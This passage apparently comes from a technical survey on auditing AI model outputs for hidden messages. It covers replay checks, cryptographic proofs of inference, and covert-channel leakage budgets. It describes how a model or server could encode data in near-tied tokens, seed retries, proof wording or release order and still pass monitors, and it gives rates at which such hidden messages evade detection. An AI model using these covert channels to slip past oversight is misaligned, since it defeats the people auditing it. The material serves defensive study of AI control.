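Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a running total of evidence instead. The total starts at 1 and changes after every reply, depending on whether the reply contains a mismatch larger than rounding would usually cause. If 5 percent of honest replies contain one, the auditor could multiply the total by 4.8 after each such reply and by 0.8 after any other. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so the total does not tend to grow. If an attacker causes large mismatches in half of the replies, the total typically passes 200 after about eight replies.

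With the alarm set at 200, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. This limit allows for errors in measuring the honest rate, but it holds only if the prompts and software remain similar to those used for that measurement.

The method caught the attacker who didn't know the seed in every series, typically after 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied, and is much harder to catch:

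| Model | Hidden bits per token | Series that raised an alarm within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

No honest series raised an alarm. The last two models are mixtures of experts, and their honest replies contained three to four times as many mismatched tokens as those of the other two, which made the attacker harder to detect. In the last row, the attacker sent about 2,100 bits without raising an alarm, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys.

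These attacks only work if the receiver can see the model's probabilities for the top few tokens, which some commercial services don't provide. But a receiver that runs the same model with the same prompt can calculate them itself.

### When the model is the sender

A replay checks the server and the random draws. It can't detect a message that comes from the model's own weights, because the replay uses the same weights and reproduces the same output.

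Suppose training has taught the prover to signal "yes" by giving `And.intro` a probability of 0.999, and "no" by giving `have` the same probability. Almost any draw then sends the right signal, and every token matches the replay. A trusted seed doesn't prevent this because it controls only the random draws, not the probabilities.

Replay can therefore expose a deliberate message if the server's software chose the tokens, whether the message is meant for a current reader or a future training run. But if the model sends the message through its own probabilities, the output passes the check.

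This check doesn't protect against traits that pass to a student unintentionally. The owl-loving teacher's lists of numbers would match a replay that included the owl instruction, apart from rounding differences. A replay without the instruction should produce extra mismatches, so the auditor should use the prompt that the developer approved, not just the one in the server's log. If the trait came from fine-tuning, using the approved prompt wouldn't help, and the auditor would have to compare the model with an earlier version or test students trained on its outputs.

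### Retries and prompts

A sender that can choose the seed can hide a message without tampering with any tokens. It can generate outputs from many different seeds and release the one that fits its message. That output passes the check because replaying the logged seed reproduces it. Rinberg and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a trusted source generates each seed, ties it to the request and limits retries.

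A prover's retries are harder to limit because it may fail many times before a proof passes the checker. A developer could fix the order of the seeds in advance and require the prover to release the first proof that passes, much as Tailor's protocol uses public randomness to break ties. The auditor would also have to replay some of the earlier attempts, because the prover could otherwise report a valid proof as a failure and select a later one.

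A sender who controls the prompt has even more freedom. The prompt could tell the model to call a variable `hp`, and the replay would confirm that the model followed its instructions. Prompts for AI agents often include text from other models or notes that the same model wrote earlier. An auditor has to trace each of these to its source and replay it too, until the only text that hasn't been replayed comes from people or other trusted sources.

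An attacker who knows the seed can also search for prompts that produce many near-ties. Keeping the seed secret makes this harder, and Rinberg and colleagues prove tighter limits on leakage when the receiver doesn't have the seed.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

To replay an output, an auditor needs access to the weights and a trusted machine to run them on. A cryptographic proof of inference lets people without the weights check the computation. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The server then proves that a model with those weights produced the output from a given prompt and, in some systems, a given seed.

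*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves how a whole reply was generated, including the random draws, which come from a seed that the server did not choose. It replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic in which every rounding step has one correct result. A replay therefore no longer has to tolerate small numerical differences, but the change in arithmetic also changes the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token differed from the original model's at 13.7 percent of positions in a standard text, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 83.2 to 81.8 percent.

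Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model once over the same tokens. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof also reveals some information about the weights, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

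These proofs have quickly become faster to generate. In late 2025, *DiFR*, a companion to the paper by Rinberg and colleagues, called them impractical, citing an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, so comparing newer systems with it exaggerates the improvement. Still, Solberg's system is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, the system behind the estimate.

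Some proofs cover less than an auditor might expect. Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights hidden and works on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, but Solberg notes that it doesn't check sampling. By default, each proof covers only the model's single most likely next token. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to check the proof.

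*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random parts of the computation, so that providers can keep their usual arithmetic. The checks are meant to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song explicitly excludes small changes to sampling and repeated tries with the provider's own random number. A proof of this kind is therefore almost no evidence against a hidden message.

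Some methods need less computation if the auditor accepts other conditions. Merbaum and colleagues have the server do the large multiplications, while the user's computer checks them and does the remaining steps itself. With this method, a laptop could generate and check 7 to 15 tokens per second from Llama 4, but the model's weights have to be public. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes about 12 milliseconds to verify an output, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. It is faster because it relies on assumptions about how internal activity differs between models, rather than on cryptography alone.

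Like a replay, even the strongest of these proofs can't detect whether the committed weights favour outputs with a message in them. It shows only that those weights produced the output, so the prover that signals with `And.intro` and `have` would pass.

The proof itself can also carry a hidden message. FlashProve's proofs are about 18.8 MB per request, and because they are zero-knowledge proofs, they use random numbers that could encode one. A developer can avoid this by having a trusted machine check the proof and pass on only the verdict.

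## Deciding how much leakage to accept

Even after a developer has standardised the format of its proofs and checked how the model sampled them, a few free choices usually remain, and someone has to decide whether to release the outputs anyway. Computer security researchers have faced similar decisions since the 1970s and learned that a single number for the leakage rate can be very misleading.

### Lampson's bill

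Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. The service can harm the customer by giving wrong results or by passing the data to the service's owner. A verifier helps only with wrong results, which leave evidence that the customer can use to claim compensation, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

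Suppose the customer stops the service from sending messages or writing files that its owner can read. The owner still receives a copy of the bill, and the service sets the amount. If any amount from $90.00 to $99.99 would look reasonable, the service can choose among 1,000 amounts and hide almost ten bits of the customer's data in the bill. Rounding to whole dollars leaves ten amounts, or 3.3 bits. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

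To stop all leakage through the bill, Lampson proposed letting the customer calculate it from published prices, with the service free to refuse the job. Companies already buy from each other this way when they use purchase orders. Other channels are harder to close. For example, a service can signal through how heavily it loads the computer, and hiding that signal may mean slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. For a customer who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead, which takes fewer resources. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so a limit may miss some.

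Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for things that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load on the computer, and called the bill a "legitimate" channel. A proof is more like the bill, because its readers are supposed to receive it. The US Department of Defense later adopted a wider definition, which covers hidden messages in proofs because it includes any channel a program can use to transfer information against the system's security policy.

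### The Defense Department's thresholds

In 1985 the US Department of Defense adopted the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, the "Orange Book", as its standard for rating computer systems. To get one of the higher ratings, a developer had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each one. The National Computer Security Center explained how to do this in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), the "Light Pink Book". After finding a channel and estimating its rate, the developer removes it, limits it or audits its use.

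For example, many operating systems numbered each new process (a running program) in sequence. A receiver could start one process, wait for the sender, and then start another. While the receiver waited, the sender either started a process, which signaled 1, or did nothing, which signaled 0. If the receiver's two processes had consecutive numbers, the signal was 0. The Center put the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random can make the rate negligible with almost no loss of speed. Other remedies have larger drawbacks. Giving each program a fixed share of memory removes one channel but can waste memory, and making the clock that programs see less precise slowed one computer by 5 to 6 percent.

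The Center told developers to estimate each rate under the best conditions for the sender, with no noise and no other programs running. They could then compare it with three thresholds from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the 1985 criteria:

| Rate | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too high for a system that anyone calls secure | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed |
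| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most applications | Slowing channels that are deeply built into a system can be very costly |
| Over 1 bit in 10 seconds | Be able to audit its use wherever possible | Auditing need not slow the system down |

None of these reasons depends on what an enemy could do with the information. In 1993 the Center acknowledged that the two lower limits were "not justified based on any specific policy" and gave two examples of why the application matters.

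In one example, a system processes 10,000 classified satellite images of crops and has a channel that leaks 10,000 bits per second. Each image has about two million bits, so an hour's leak would contain about 18 images, or less than 0.2 percent of the total. The Center considered this threat negligible, partly because an audit would probably detect a leak that went on for so long. In the other example, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. Its channel leaks only 0.1 bits per second, 100,000 times slower than the first, but it is much more dangerous because it would leak a key in less than 11 minutes.

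These thresholds are no longer official policy. The US standards agency NIST lists the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), which includes the Orange Book, as withdrawn on 1 January 2000. NIST's current catalogue of security controls still covers covert channels. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, organisations using this control must identify possible channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth, but the control isn't part of the standard set for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems. Under an optional addition, which STIG Viewer reproduces, organisations must also reduce the bandwidth to a value they choose.

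### A budget for 10,000 proofs a day

If a prover releases 10,000 proofs a day, each with the 19.6 bits of free choice in the example lemma, it can leak up to 196,000 bits a day. That is about 2.3 bits per second, which is above the 1985 limit of one bit per second. If a formatter standardises the names and the order of the hypotheses, each proof can carry one bit and the rate falls to about 0.12 bits per second. Under the 1985 guideline, a leak at that rate would be acceptable in most applications, although the developer should be able to audit it. If the prover released only 8,600 proofs a day, the rate would fall just below 0.1 bits per second, and the developer wouldn't need to be able to audit the leak under the guideline.

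But 0.12 bits per second adds up to 1,250 bytes a day, enough for about 200 words of English. In a year it comes to about 456 kilobytes, the length of a novel. Published proofs stay available, so a receiver can collect them for months before decoding them. The table shows how long different messages would take to send.

| Message | At 19.6 bits per proof | At 1 bit per proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 9 seconds | 9 seconds |
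| 256-bit encryption key | 2 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Page of text (2,000 bytes) | 2 hours | 1.6 days |
| 10 MB of source code | 13 months | 22 years |
| 1 TB of model weights | 112,000 years | 2.2 million years |

The formatter is useful against the theft of source code, which would be out of date after 22 years. It helps protect an encryption key only if the key changes more often than every 37 minutes, and it does not protect the yes-or-no answer.

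This budget counts only the information inside the proofs. If a reader can also see which tasks failed, each task has three possible outcomes instead of two, and the limit rises from 1 bit per task to about 1.6. A prover that also chooses the order of release could send much more, because 10,000 proofs can be ordered in 10,000! ways. That is enough to carry about 118,000 bits a day, nearly 12 times as much as the proofs can carry after formatting. The developer can remove this channel by releasing the proofs in order of task number.

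The auditor also has to add up the leakage from systems that work side by side. Ten provers that each leak 0.05 bits per second would individually pass the 0.1-bit threshold, but together they could leak 0.5 bits per second. The Center recommended considering such combinations, though the 1985 criteria did not require it.

An average rate can also hide a short burst. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a channel that sends its first bit in one unit of time, the second in two, the third in four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate falls towards zero and the channel's long-run capacity is zero. But it can send a four-bit message without errors in 15 units. Another example in the paper also has zero capacity, but it sends 100 bits perfectly in the first unit of time and only noise after that. Similarly, a single very large proof can carry a lot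 of hidden data even if the prover never releases another.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion", which specifies how many bits a system may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed amount of leaked information would compromise from those that only a high, continuous rate would compromise. The encryption keys belong in the first group and the satellite images in the second.

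### When one bit is enough

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (June 2026), Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting the number of bits leaked may not limit harm at all if the sender chooses what to leak based on the consequences. The paper uses Lampson's example of the bill, but assumes that the service and its owner can reason.

A strategic sender can work out which fact in a customer's record would do the most harm if leaked, such as whether the customer has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. An ordinary program has no reason to leak that fact rather than an arbitrary fragment of the record. If the receiver can also work out which fact that is, the bill doesn't have to identify it and needs to carry only the answer, which may be a single bit.

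The limit on the number of bits still holds in this case, but it no longer shows that the harm is small. Schroeder de Witt argues that it does so only if at least one of these conditions is true:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could settle on.

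For a short message, an auditor of verified outputs would struggle to show that the models aren't strategic, that they share little knowledge, or that they can't develop a shared code. Nobody can fully specify what a trained model will do, so strategic behavior is hard to rule out in a capable one. Two copies of the same model share a great deal of knowledge. Experiments by Dineen and colleagues suggest that some models can develop a shared code through repeated contact and others can't, but an auditor can't assume that the models under review are among those that can't.

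The condition on capacity is also demanding. A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of one bit, so total leakage must stay below one bit for as long as the fact matters. If only one customer in a thousand has the diagnosis, the entropy, and therefore the limit, is about 0.011 bits. A prover with one free bit in each proof violates both limits with its first proof.

The paper makes a theoretical argument and reports no new experiments. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers already knew the amount of information leaked may not match the harm it does, because those who study quantitative information flow measure a leak by what an adversary gains from it. The paper adds that the communicating agents may themselves choose the most harmful fact to leak, using shared knowledge that the overseer lacks.

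Many harms need a lot of bits, and Schroeder de Witt agrees that ordinary limits on capacity often work in those cases. But other harms can need only one bit. Suppose the prover's earlier work on a company's unreleased chip revealed whether the design has a serious security flaw. The prover can signal "yes" with one proof route and "no" with the other. Reducing its free choice from 19.6 bits to one doesn't prevent this leak, because the answer still fits in one proof.

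Adding a little noise doesn't help much either. Suppose a trusted machine knows both routes and switches between them at random in 40 percent of the proofs. The sender can repeat its answer in 101 proofs, which takes about 15 minutes, and a receiver that goes with the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message through if the sender has any effect on the channel, however small. Switching routes at random in exactly half of the proofs would remove that effect, because the final route would no longer depend on the sender's choice.

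The limit helps with 10 MB of source code, increasing the time needed to leak it from 13 months to 22 years. But the sender may be able to replace a long message with a short one. For example, if the receiver can reach the server that stores the code, the sender only has to leak the password. The auditor therefore has to ask how short a harmful message could be, given what the receiver already knows and can do.

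When that message is very short, the developer has to remove the channel or restrict what the receiver can do with the message. For example, the developer could block any model that reads the proofs from accessing the chip company's systems, or require a person to approve the model's actions. Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems so that undetected communication can't cause unacceptable harm, but the paper offers few concrete ways to do so.

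Schroeder de Witt also expects the problem to get worse as models improve, because better monitors mainly help developers detect messages and reduce capacity, while better agents can do more with whatever capacity is left. Nobody has tested this prediction. A better monitor might also recognise harmful actions sooner, and Schroeder de Witt accepts that this could help if the actions become visible before the harm is done.

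### Why bits per second don't suit training data

A rate in bits per second is useful only when the time a message takes to arrive matters, which it usually doesn't in training. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 proofs a day for 90 days, with one free bit in each, and then trains a new prover on all 900,000 in four hours. The free bits left the first prover at 0.12 bits per second, but the new prover received them at about 62 bits per second. If the developer had taken ten years to collect the same proofs, the new prover would have learned the same things from them.

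Another problem with counting bits is that fewer bits don't always mean a weaker effect when a trait passes without anyone sending it. Zhang and colleagues improved a student model's coding with word choices that carried less information than the formatted prover can leak in a day. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that preferences passed more strongly through shorter numbers.

An auditor of training data should report these instead:

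- how many accepted outputs came from each model, what share of the training set they make up, and how many times the student trains on them
- the total number of free bits in the training set, as a limit on what a deliberate sender could encode
- the base models of the teacher and student, and the training method
- the results of transmission tests for each trait, including the largest effect that the tests could have missed

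### What an audit statement should claim

The Center's rules for documenting covert channels, which *The Rainbow Books* reproduces, are a good starting point. A developer had to describe each channel, show how it calculated the bandwidth, explain how it had removed or limited the channel, and justify leaving any channel unaudited. The Center also wanted independent evaluators to be able to reproduce the analysis. After limiting a channel, the developer had to measure it again, because an estimate made beforehand doesn't show that the remedy works.

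For verified outputs, the statement also has to identify the possible senders and receivers. This is what one might look like for the prover with a formatter, using invented test results:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Channels covered | Text of the exported proofs, order of release, and which tasks failed. We did not examine the exact time of each release. |
| Assumed sender | The prover model, which may choose any valid proof and may deliberately fail a task. We assume that nobody has tampered with the formatter. |
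| Assumed receivers | Any model that reads the published proofs, with or without a secret key, and the training run for the next prover. |
| Ceiling | 1.6 bits per task, or about 15,900 bits a day and 5.8 million bits a year, for all provers together. |
| Tests run | We altered 1,000 proofs by hand, and the formatter removed every change of name or order. In transmission tests with LoRA, we found no difference between students, but could have missed a rise of up to 6 percentage points. |
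| Remaining risk | A yes-or-no answer or an encryption key could get through within an hour. Sending 10 MB of source code would take about 14 years. We did not test full fine-tuning or traits other than a favourite animal. |

The ceiling covers only the listed channels, so the statement should not present it as the most the system can leak. It also should not claim that the proofs contain no hidden messages. If the auditor looked for messages and found none, the statement can include that result, but it should also note that a sender with a secret key could have hidden one that no practical test would detect.

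The auditor can supply these facts without deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Center let the officials who approved a system for a particular environment set the limits, because they knew what information the system would handle and who might want it. For a prover, that decision belongs to the people responsible for the systems that will read its proofs or train on them. They should ask for a new audit if the prover's output grows, if its proofs go to a new kind of reader, or if the developer changes the base model or the training method.
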